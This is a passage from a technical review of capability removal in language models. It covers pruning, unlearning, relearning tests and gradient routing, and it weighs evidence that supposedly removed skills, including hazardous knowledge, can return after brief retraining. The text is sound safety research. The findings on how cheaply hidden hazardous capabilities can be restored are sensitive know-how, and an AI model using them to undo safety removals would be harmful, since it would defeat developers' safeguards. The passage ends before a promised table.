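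Few of the experiments on finding skills were designed to rule out these possibilities. Bair and colleagues contrast their work with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge reliably, and say they were "damaging model performance for the purpose of localization". Pochinkov and Schoots did want to remove skills, and suspect that methods like theirs are more likely than other ways of controlling a model to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. But they didn't retrain their pruned models to check, because retraining large models takes a lot of compute. They say they would have used the anamnesis index, which is based on how much retraining a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set.

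Retraining takes the most compute of any test, so it makes sense to do it last. A tester can first read the edited model's outputs, then try new datasets and phrasings, then check related skills.

### Checks that need no training

Reading the outputs shows whether the model is giving wrong answers or has stopped giving answers at all. Siam and colleagues counted how often their pruned models fell into what they call traps, where the model repeats itself or never ends its answer. After losing about 30% of its neurons, the larger mathematics model still solved 68.7% of the word problems but fell into a trap on 99.7% of them. It usually worked out an answer and then repeated symbols until it ran out of space. Siam and colleagues counted these answers as correct, but a marking program that rejected unfinished answers would have given the same model a score near zero. It therefore helps to record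 where in the output the breakdown begins.

Changing the prompt can make just as much difference. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), a model learned a set of procedures and then trained on a new task until it got all 408 requests for the old procedures wrong. When the experimenters added the name of the required procedure to each request, without changing the model, it got 69.85% of them completely right. The name gives away part of the answer, so they also gave these prompts to the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on the procedures. It picked the right procedure 92.65% of the time but never completed a whole task correctly. The trained model had therefore kept much of what it had learned, even though it had scored zero without the names. Its score had fallen because of further training, not pruning, but the same check would work on a pruned model.

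Testing related skills can show that a model has lost less than it seems. The smallest Llama could still do bare calculations after losing the heads that Bair and colleagues had found using word problems. A tester who removes addition should also check whether the model can still total a bill or keep score in a game, because success at either would mean that some part of the network still adds.

### Reading a relearning curve

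To draw a relearning curve, a tester briefly trains the edited model on examples of the removed skill, tests it at intervals on problems that weren't in the training data, and plots its score against the amount of training. One curve is hard to interpret by itself because a good network can learn a new skill quickly, so the tester also needs a curve from a model that never had the skill but is otherwise equally capable.

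In this invented example, a model that scored 70% on a coding test has been pruned in two different ways.

| Model | Before retraining | 200 examples | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned model A | 3% | 40% | 58% | 66% | 69% |
| Pruned model B | 3% | 5% | 16% | 40% | 61% |
| Model that never learned to code | 3% | 4% | 15% | 40% | 61% |

Before retraining, pruning looks equally successful in both models. But model A gets back to 40% after 200 examples, while the model that never learned to code needs 5,000, so model A must still have contained most of what coding requires. Model B learns no faster than a model starting without the skill, which is about the best result a removal can achieve.

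The final scores are much less informative. After 20,000 examples, models A and B are only eight points apart, and a tester who reported only these scores might conclude that both removals had failed. It is better to choose a score in advance, such as 40%, and compare how many examples each model needs to reach it.

The retraining examples also have to cover the whole skill. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) reports that a driving network failed all five sets of tasks after heavy pruning. Retraining mostly on examples from one set restored only two of the five, while retraining on a balanced selection restored all five.

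The main practical difficulty is getting a model to compare against. Nobody has a copy of Llama that never learned to code, and training one would cost about as much as training Llama did.

For facts, there is a way round this. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that can't be worked out from the first group. If the second group comes back, the model can't have just learned it. Their measure is

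recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the second group. For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was above 88% in their tests, and they conclude that the unlearning methods had hidden most of the information. Making the unlearning stronger didn't prevent the recovery, even when it did serious damage to the retain set.

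The rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it overstates the recovery somewhat. Suppose the original model scores 60% on questions with four options. Random guessing would score 25%, which is already a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, so the model would still have recovered most (79%) of the original's accuracy above chance.

The same test is harder to use on a skill. Training a model on some addition problems teaches it to solve others, so success on new problems doesn't show that it already had the skill before this training.

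### Do pruned skills come back?

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested this on small models in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They first trained DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, for three epochs (passes through the training data) to pick out names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how much their average response to place names differed from their average response to other words, a method Antverg and Belinkov had compared with other rankings. They set the top half of the neurons to zero and retrained the model on the original task. They did the same with DistilGPT2, and also tried setting a random half of its neurons to zero.

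The scores below are F1, which combines the share of names the model found with the share of its answers that were right. A perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, chosen neurons | DistilGPT2, chosen neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
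| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost the skill of finding names almost completely after pruning, then regained nearly all of it in two epochs. It had needed only three epochs to learn the task originally. A half-pruned DistilBERT that had never learned the task might have done as well after two epochs, but the main experiments don't include one. The result therefore shows that half a network can relearn the task, but not that the skill survived the pruning.

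The DistilGPT2 results are weaker still. Removing the chosen neurons did less damage than removing random ones, so the ranking evidently hadn't found the neurons the task depended on. The model also ended up better than it had been before pruning, which means some of the "recovery" was further learning.

Lo and colleagues also tracked which layers of DistilBERT contained the neurons most responsive to place names. Before pruning, layer 6 had the largest share, at 22%. After retraining, layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%, and layer 6 had only 9%. Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to something similar. One neuron in layer 5 had originally responded most strongly to a mixed group of words that included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs, it still responded to those two words but also to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". This would make a second removal harder, because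 the new place-name neurons also respond to other words.

Siam and colleagues retrained much newer models on about 7,000 examples of mathematics or code, going through them twice and adjusting only a small set of added weights. These are the results for the models that had lost about 35% of their feed-forward neurons.

| Qwen2.5 model | Intact | After pruning | After retraining | Share of the loss regained |
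|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion weights | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 44% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion weights | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% | 47% |
| Code, 7 billion weights | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% | 59% |
| Code, 1.5 billion weights | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% | 43% |

Part of the gain may come from answers that end properly. After pruning, the smallest code model fell into traps in 92% of cases, and retraining reduced this to 1.5%.

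But these models had lost the neurons that the task needed least, so the table shows how well a compressed model can be repaired, not whether a skill that someone tried to remove can be restored. The models relevant to that question are from the reverse experiment and got nothing right after losing the 10% of neurons that most favoured the task, but the recovery results don't cover them. The results do show that damage from pruning can be hard to repair, since three of the four models regained less than half of what they had lost despite thousands of examples.

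A toy experiment in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) comes closer to a proper test. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to compute whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. Each network learned two such skills, each involving nine positions, by building on easier problems with three positions. Michaud and colleagues then pruned the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, to try to remove the second, and trained the pruned network for 1,000 more steps.

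A thousand steps is too little training to learn a nine-position problem without the easier ones. In a version with 16 positions, none of 40 networks learned the hard problem alone within two billion examples. If a skill returns after so few steps, part of its mechanism must have survived, so the test needs no separate comparison model. The second skill often returned in part, but it didn't return in some networks that differed only in their random starting weights. It never returned in networks that Michaud and colleagues had first trained with a penalty designed to make them easier to prune.

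They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, aiming to keep its ability to predict Python. After a moderate amount of retraining on Python, models that had lost randomly chosen units did as well as models that had lost the lowest-scoring units. Retraining can apparently compensate for the loss of quite different sets of units, so choosing carefully which units to remove may not keep a skill from returning.

Published tests from 2025 and 2026 of whether models can relearn pruned skills are hard to find. A good place to start would be the version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Kum and colleagues pruned, which reduced its coding score to zero. Retraining that model on code and tracking how quickly its score recovers would show whether the pruning removed the underlying skill or only lowered the score.

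### Skills hidden by training

There is more evidence about skills that further training has suppressed. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers whose skills they knew exactly. They built some with Tracr, which writes a program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

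In one experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the new training data, the second letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the first. If the difference was two, the model could get every answer right by counting the first letter and adding two. They call such an added step a wrapper. They found that fine-tuning rarely changed the original skill and typically put a wrapper around it, often in just a few weights or neurons. When a model seemed to have lost a skill, a few steps of training on some of its original data were enough to make it use the skill again.

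The models were tiny, and the fine-tuning was meant to teach a new task, not to destroy an old skill. Jain and colleagues also count a skill as present if a simple linear readout can recover its result from some layer. This definition is generous, since the model may not use that result, so the skill's quick return is better evidence than the readout that it was still there.

Hidden skills can eventually decay. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. Soon the models almost never produced the other half. They could still interpret text that used those rules, and this ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. The time needed to suppress the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the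 time needed to lose the internal representation was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would double the first and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to the accumulation of random noise in the updates. They saw a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

Marosi and Antal (2026) make the most direct comparison with models that never had the skill, in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models of up to 163 million weights and studied one skill, replying legally when the king is in check. Some models were never trained on these replies, although the replies still appeared in the game records they were given as input. Others learned the skill and then lost it because the experimenters stopped training them on it, used gradient ascent, or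 scrambled the relevant internal vectors.

Starting from the same score, the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training to acquire it as the models it had been removed from. For writing chemical formulas as text, they needed 4 to 11 times as much. For making verbs agree with their subjects, they needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as much, but removal hadn't lowered that skill to the level of a model that never had it.

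Marosi and Antal also continued training the chess models on data that contained no replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models that had undergone gradient ascent were again putting 81 to 91% of the relevant probability on legal replies. In the models that had never had the skill, that share changed by less than three percentage points. Nothing in this training taught the skill, so the edited models must still have had it. A developer could run the same test on any edited model by training it briefly on the retain set and watching the forget score. The test needs no comparison model, and it would also detect a skill that returns by accident when a customer fine-tunes the model for something else.

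Marosi and Antal's results also show why an untrained network is the wrong comparison. Chess models that had never learned the skill picked it up with less than 1% of the training an untrained network needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting a short warm-up. Even a perfect removal would therefore look superficial if the model's relearning speed were compared with an untrained network's. The chess models learned faster partly because they had already learned something about the skill from the rest of the game. When the researchers scrambled the correct replies, an untrained network learned the scrambled rule as easily as the real one, but the chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training for the scrambled rule.

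None of these models was pruned to remove the skill. Pruning might remove it more thoroughly, since a weight set to zero retains nothing, but the network could still relearn the skill using its remaining weights.

### Is a skill that is costly to restore good enough?

A defender of pruning can reply that erasure is too strict a standard, since even a model that never learned a skill can acquire it. Marosi and Antal trained a model with seven billion weights after removing 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Once the documents were back in its training data, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the training the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. If leaving the data out gives so little protection, it is unreasonable to demand complete protection from pruning. A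 removal that forces people to collect thousands of examples and pay for training will still stop many of them from restoring the skill.

That is right, but it matters most when a company keeps the weights private and users can't train the model. It is less reassuring when the weights are public, because one person can restore the skill and share the result, and nobody else has to repeat the work.

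The argument also depends on the skill being hard to restore, and a low forget score doesn't establish that. When Marosi and Antal returned only a tenth of the training signal for replies to check, 51 of 52 chess models that had once had the skill reached the target level, and half of those reached it before any of the signal was returned. Only 5 of 13 models that had never had the skill reached it. So a shortage of examples, which may be the main obstacle for someone seeking a rare and dangerous skill, gave almost no protection when the skill was only hidden.

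A developer who makes this argument should publish the relearning curve with it. The curve gives only an upper limit on the training needed, because better examples or different training settings might restore the skill sooner. In the invented example, the 5,000 examples needed to restore model B's coding might be a useful obstacle, but an experienced programmer could write the 200 that model A needed in a few days.

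## Whether skills are harder to localize than facts

Facts seem easier to localize than skills because a fact is small and simple to test. Bair and colleagues treat the localization of facts as an established success and ask whether it extends to skills. However, *Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that researchers can trace capabilities, but not individual facts, to particular neurons. If facts are easier to locate, a developer may do better to delete the facts that a dangerous skill depends on than to target the skill itself.

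### The arguments on each side

Skills should be harder to localize than facts because they have many parts. A school word problem takes reading and writing as well as arithmetic, so a search for the units behind word problems will find many that support reading and writing, which a developer has to leave intact.

Skills are also harder to trace. To trace a fact, an experimenter can change one unit at a time and measure the probability of a single word, such as "Seattle" after a sentence about the Space Needle. A request for a sorting program has many correct answers, so no single word can be measured this way. The experimenter has to let the model write whole programs and then run them, which is slower and less precise. A model may also have several ways to do the same job. Barez and colleagues point out that a transformer can process the same information in many components, and that the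 ones it uses can depend on the input.

Skills may instead be easier to localize than facts, because they can be tested on more prompts. As an invented example, suppose that ablating a certain unit lowers a score by 1 point on average, but that the effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 3. On one prompt, the effect is too small to distinguish from the noise. Averaging over 100 arithmetic problems reduces the noise to 3/√100, or 0.3, which makes the effect easy to detect. A single fact might have only five natural wordings, which leaves the noise at 3/√5, or 1.3, still larger than the effect. Shared machinery is also more useful for a skill than for a fact, since the network uses the same skill on a great many inputs during training.

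Research on training data gives some support for this last point. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly individual training documents influenced a model's answers. Documents that influenced one reasoning question tended to influence others of the same type, often because they demonstrated a procedure. Different factual questions relied on mostly separate sets of documents. However, this method doesn't identify which units the model uses, and two questions can draw on the same documents and still use different neurons.

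### How consistent is the trace of a fact?

If a fact has a fixed location, a search should find it in the same place however the question is worded. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, an open language model. They took 1,000 facts, had another model reword each one four times, and applied three existing localization methods to all five wordings. One method looks for neurons, one for whole layers, and one for chains of connected parts.

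According to the paper's results section, two wordings of a fact shared 37.3% of their neurons, 32.7% of their layers and 7.2% of their chains. The introduction instead gives 27.5% for neurons, 37.3% for layers and 32.7% for chains, so it isn't clear which method did best. The highest overlap in both versions is 37.3%.

Huang and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods can't localize individual facts is too strong for the neuron results. The search found about 15 neurons for each wording of a fact, and GPT-J has roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of that size would almost never share even one. An overlap of 27.5% or 37.3% between wordings means a fact has some stable neurons and many others that depend on the wording.

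They next tested whether the located parts matter. Doubling the activations of the chosen neurons made the correct answer more likely for 85.1% of facts, but doubling random neurons did so for 72.3%. Setting the chosen neurons to zero made the answer less likely for 72.4% of facts, but zeroing random neurons did so for 82.6%. These percentages reflect only the direction of each change. A fall in probability from 60% to 59.9% counts as much as a fall to 1%, so the chosen neurons could still have had much larger effects than the random ones.

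Researchers have edited facts by changing a single layer, and found that other layers worked about as well as the one the localization method had picked. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove where the old answer was stored, because a developer can write a new one into many places.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured consistency in three models with a more lenient score:

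consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for at least one wording

They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a cut-off. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of the facts were inconsistent under all three localization methods, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. The share depends on the cut-off, and a second way of choosing it gave 70% for Llama 3. But the scores are low whatever the cut-off. Inconsistent facts in Llama 3 averaged about 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged under 0.2.

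They then tried to erase facts from Llama 3 8B by setting the weights of the located neurons to zero. They used either the neurons found for one wording or those found for any wording. The first three scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Facts | Neurons removed | Erased in the original wording | Erased in other wordings | Unrelated questions unaffected | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
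| Consistent | From one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | From all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | From one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | From all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For an inconsistent fact, removing the neurons identified from one wording hardly affected the others. Removing the neurons for every wording worked better, but the erasure score was still only 0.40 and the model's perplexity doubled. The cut that Kum and colleagues used to eliminate coding from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised perplexity by 84%. This comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different texts and Chen and colleagues used only five passages at a time. Still, a failed attempt to delete one fact can apparently do as much general damage as deleting a whole skill.

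Chen and colleagues suggest that neurons are tied to the wording of a question rather than to the fact it asks about, and that attention selects the neurons for each wording. If that is right, a developer who wants to delete a fact has to anticipate every way of asking about it.

### Evidence that some facts do have a location

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports much more compact localization for entities, such as particular people. The experimenters ran many templated prompts about the same entity and looked for neurons that responded consistently across them. For a substantial subset of entities, recalling the facts depended on a few neurons in early layers. Activating just one of these neurons was mostly enough to recall facts about the entity, compared with controls that used an average entity or the wrong neuron. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in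 the other models tested.

These findings conflict less with those of Chen and colleagues than they seem to. An entity is the subject of many facts, so an experimenter can locate it by averaging over many prompts, as with a skill. Removing an entity neuron is also a poor way to delete one fact, because it would presumably affect the model's recall of every other fact about that entity.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) made a more direct comparison, applying the same kind of search to facts and to grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. Several forms of agreement localized to a small number of feed-forward neurons, in much the same way as facts. But editing those neurons had too little effect to change the model's final prediction, and the neurons seemed to respond to shallow cues, such as which words often occur together.

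So the fact and the skill were about equally hard to localize when the search was the same. But agreement is a very narrow skill with a one-word answer. It doesn't have the many steps or the many correct answers that are supposed to make skills hard to localize.

### Capability neurons

Huang and colleagues began with 1,000 pairs of requests that had the same content but tested different capabilities. For example, one request might ask for the answer to 1 + 1 and the other for Python code that computes it. They then used gradients to find the parameters that respond to each request. The overlap in these parameters was 15.6% between the two requests in a pair, compared with 7.3% among all the mathematics requests and 8.6% among all the coding requests.

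They take the last two figures as a sign that requests for the same capability have parameters in common. Two requests with the same content shared about twice as much as requests for the same capability, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the percentages may not be comparable, because a parameter had to be common to a large collection of requests to count toward the capability figure, and to only two to count toward the content figure.

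Their main result is stronger. Their method combines many samples of the same type to find what they call commonality neurons, and they report an overlap rate of 96.42% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They conclude from experiments across datasets that these neurons support a capability and can improve performance on it. The high overlap is believable because Christ and colleagues' lists of mathematics weights were about as stable.

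The contrast between 96% for a skill and 37% for a fact is the best evidence that skills are easier to find, but the comparison isn't fair because the skill neurons come from many samples and the fact neurons from one prompt at a time. Pooling samples removes noise whatever the target is. A fair test would look for a fact's neurons using a hundred wordings, or a skill's neurons using a single problem. One word problem, reworded five times, probably wouldn't give nearly the same list of neurons each time.

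### Hazardous knowledge and the heads that choose an answer

Bair and colleagues also tried their search for attention heads on WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP tests a large body of specialist facts, which falls between a single fact and a skill. In Llama-3.1-8B they found only weak localization. The heads for the three subjects overlapped, and none of their methods produced a large drop in score. The same search had found heads in this model whose removal cut its mathematics score by about half.

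This result is only weak evidence that skills are easier to localize than knowledge in general, because Bair and colleagues searched only attention heads. Many researchers believe that facts are mainly in feed-forward layers, so searching the neurons there might have worked better.

The results were very different in the smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, where one or two heads accounted for most of the loss in all three subjects. Ablating just one of them lowered the WMDP score to about 25%, the level of guessing, and barely changed the average score on three general tests. A developer who saw only these results would think that a single head held the model's hazardous knowledge.

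However, the same ablation also reduced MMLU, the general knowledge test, to about 25%. Bair and colleagues therefore call these "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads and suggest that they handle the format of the questions. But not every multiple-choice test depends on them, since scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, held up. This may be because testers usually score MMLU and WMDP by the letter the model picks, but ARC by the probability of each answer's text. A model without these heads might know the answer but be unable to match it to a letter.

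Asking the same hazardous questions without answer options would show whether the knowledge was still there. Bair and colleagues found no such heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that heads for specific kinds of knowledge may appear only in larger models, but the weak results for this model are little evidence for that.

### How a model does arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test case because it is a skill, but each problem, like a factual question, has one correct answer to trace. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different calculation and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

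Very few attention heads mattered for arithmetic. Each of these copied a number or the operator to the final position, where feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of the network produced the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) had described the same overall pathway. For facts about entities, by contrast, the decisive neurons were in early layers.

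In the later feed-forward layers, only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were needed for accurate answers. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. It would be active for 226 − 68, which is 158. If a second neuron raised the probability of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised the probability of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then 158 would be the only number promoted by all three, even though no single neuron computes the subtraction.

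Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. Their automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, from a list they made by inspecting activations. The list may miss some structure, but ablation supports the general account. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by 29 points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Removing neurons from several of the rules that apply to a particular problem lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

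Any one calculation is easy to break, but arithmetic as a whole is laborious to remove because there is no single component that does all of it. In Llama 3 8B, each operation has 3,200 important neurons, about 45% of which are unique to that operation. A forget set of only additions would miss many of the neurons for multiplication, and a forget set of small numbers could miss rules that apply to large ones. Removing multiplication while keeping addition would also be difficult, because the two operations may share many of the remaining neurons.

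The rules also make skills harder to distinguish from facts. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism between an algorithm and memorisation, because each rule is a small memorised association that applies to many problems. A model that does arithmetic this way has something closer to a large collection of overlapping facts than to the written method children learn.

### What falls when memorised text is removed

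Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of arithmetic in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, though they started from a different problem. They wanted to remove memorised passages from OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, without specifying which passages. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises as its weights move in a given direction.

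For one memorised passage, curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change to the weights along them destroys the exact wording. These directions differ from passage to passage. If 1,000 passages each have a curvature of 100 in a direction that matters to no other passage, the curvature in each of these directions is only 0.1 when averaged over all the passages. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 2 for each, averages 2. Averaged curvature is therefore higher in directions that many inputs share than in those that serve only a few.

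To estimate these averages, the team ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output (the slope of the loss with respect to each output). They found the main directions of variation in each, v₁, v₂, … for the inputs and u₁, u₂, … for the gradients, with strengths μ and λ. The matrix can then be written as a sum:

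W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature of each term is λᵢ × μⱼ. They sorted the terms by curvature, kept the highest ones, which together made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the feed-forward matrices in each of three later layers.

The share of memorised passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other abilities varied widely.

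| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced performance in mathematics more than in factual recall, and hardly affected logic. The damage could be very specific. In a word problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. On a harder test of general knowledge, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

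The effect also varied among facts. Accuracy fell by a few points at most on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but by 78% of its original value on the chief executives of companies. Frequently used facts seem to depend more on shared directions, as skills do, while rare facts seem to depend more on directions that little else uses.

This suggests that dividing abilities into skills and facts is less useful than considering how many inputs share a mechanism. Logic and common facts mostly survived the cut, while arithmetic and rare facts didn't. However, the percentages aren't corrected for guessing, so abilities tested with few answer options seem less damaged than they are. Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that the flat directions could contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic rather than memorised answers.

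The edit would be a poor way to remove arithmetic, because it left about two-thirds of the mathematics score in place and also removed a good part of the model's factual knowledge.

### Three senses of "harder"

Whether skills are harder than facts depends on the goal, which may be to find the units involved, to remove them without damaging other abilities, or to keep the removed ability from returning.

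Skills are probably easier to find than facts. An experimenter can use hundreds of examples of a skill, and lists of weights or neurons chosen this way are very stable, while the neurons found for a fact change with the wording. Attention heads are an exception, since repeated searches for mathematics heads often agreed only on the most important ones. A stable list can also be incomplete. Arithmetic has thousands of important neurons, and other sets of units may be able to do some of the same work.

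With ideal tools, a fact would be easier than a skill to remove cleanly. Nothing else fails if a model forgets which city the Space Needle is in, but a model without arithmetic will also do worse at physics, accounting and much of programming, however precise the removal. Facts aren't clearly easier to remove with existing tools. Ablating the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B did little measured damage to its other abilities, but trying to erase inconsistent facts from every wording seriously damaged a similar model. The mathematics result looks better partly because the general tests included little that depends on mathematics.

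Skills should be harder than facts to keep out of a model after removal, because the model can relearn a skill's rules from new examples or build on related abilities, as Marosi and Antal found with chess. A model that has really lost an arbitrary fact can't work it out from other facts and has to be given it again. But facts also came back in Deeb and Roger's retraining tests, and Merullo and colleagues expect memorised text to resurface after further training.

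The missing experiment would put a skill and a set of facts through the same procedure in the same model. Experimenters would use the same number of prompts for each target, such as a hundred arithmetic problems and a hundred wordings of every fact, and search both attention heads and feed-forward neurons. They would then remove enough heads and neurons to eliminate the same share of each ability above guessing, compare the damage to everything else the model can do, and retrain both edited models. For the skill, they would also need a comparison model that had never learned it, and the cost of training one is probably the main reason nobody has a good answer yet.

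## Training networks so that a skill can be removed

A developer who controls training can set some units aside beforehand, make the network learn a skill in those units, and delete them at the end. This avoids having to search the finished network for the parts behind the skill.

The usual alternative is data filtering, which leaves text about the skill out of the training data. It works well if the filter catches nearly all of that text. But the skill is then unavailable to every user, so a developer who wants some users to have it must train a second model.

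### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues call their method gradient routing. In ordinary training, the gradients (slopes of the loss) from each example can change every weight. With gradient routing, an example's label determines which weights that example can change. In their main experiment on language models, the method has three steps.

1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the network from scratch. Retain text changes all the weights as usual. For chosen words in forget text, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning. All the neurons still help to make the predictions.
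3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on retain text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, and it kept this advantage after retraining on 64 forget stories. It also harmed performance on the other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed. When every forget story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU, the method that scrambles internal vectors, after adjusting for the general damage.

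The model in the virology experiment with the 20 marker words had 700 million weights, and its removable part was 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The table shows how much the loss rose above its original value.

| Text | Just after deletion | After repair and retraining on two virology texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the neurons initially harmed performance on ordinary text more than on the target, hazardous biology. This reversed only after 32 steps of repair. By the end, perplexity was about 20% higher on hazardous biology and 3% higher on ordinary text, so the removal was selective but far from complete.

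### Why some labels can be missing

Filtering fails on unlabelled text because the model learns from it as usual. Cloud and colleagues attribute gradient routing's better result to an effect they call absorption. The labelled examples build useful features in the chosen units. Those units are also active on similar unlabelled text and already help predict it, so the other units have less to learn.

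Similarly, when they confined learning about the word "California" to one coordinate of the running vector, that coordinate also became linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed. Absorption makes up for incomplete labels, but it could also capture related knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the point at which the method blocks learning. For neuron i in a simple feed-forward layer, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Then

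slope for the output column vᵢ = f(kᵢ·x) × g

slope for the input row kᵢ = (vᵢ·g) × f′(kᵢ·x) × x

where f′ is the slope of f. The original method blocks the gradient at the neuron's activation, which replaces vᵢ·g with zero. The input row then stops learning from forget text, but the output column doesn't. Earlier layers also lose the part of the learning signal that passes back through this neuron. Selective gradient masking calculates every gradient normally and only then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It does this in all layers, so forget text can't change either the rows or the columns of protected neurons.

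In this method, text labelled "forget" changes only the units set aside for it. The network processes text labelled "retain" with those units switched off, so it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

To test the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish, the skill to be removed. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the Spanish parts, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Therefore, less than 1% of what the model could have learned from the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas with filtering all of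 it would have.

Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest model compared had 64 million weights. Filtering also did better than masking on English, and masking would have had no advantage in forgetting if the filter had caught all the Spanish.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

The more realistic test used a model with 254 million weights and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

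The percentages below show how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high percentage is good for biology and bad for the other subjects. The last column shows how many more training steps it takes to bring biology back to the level of an unfiltered model.

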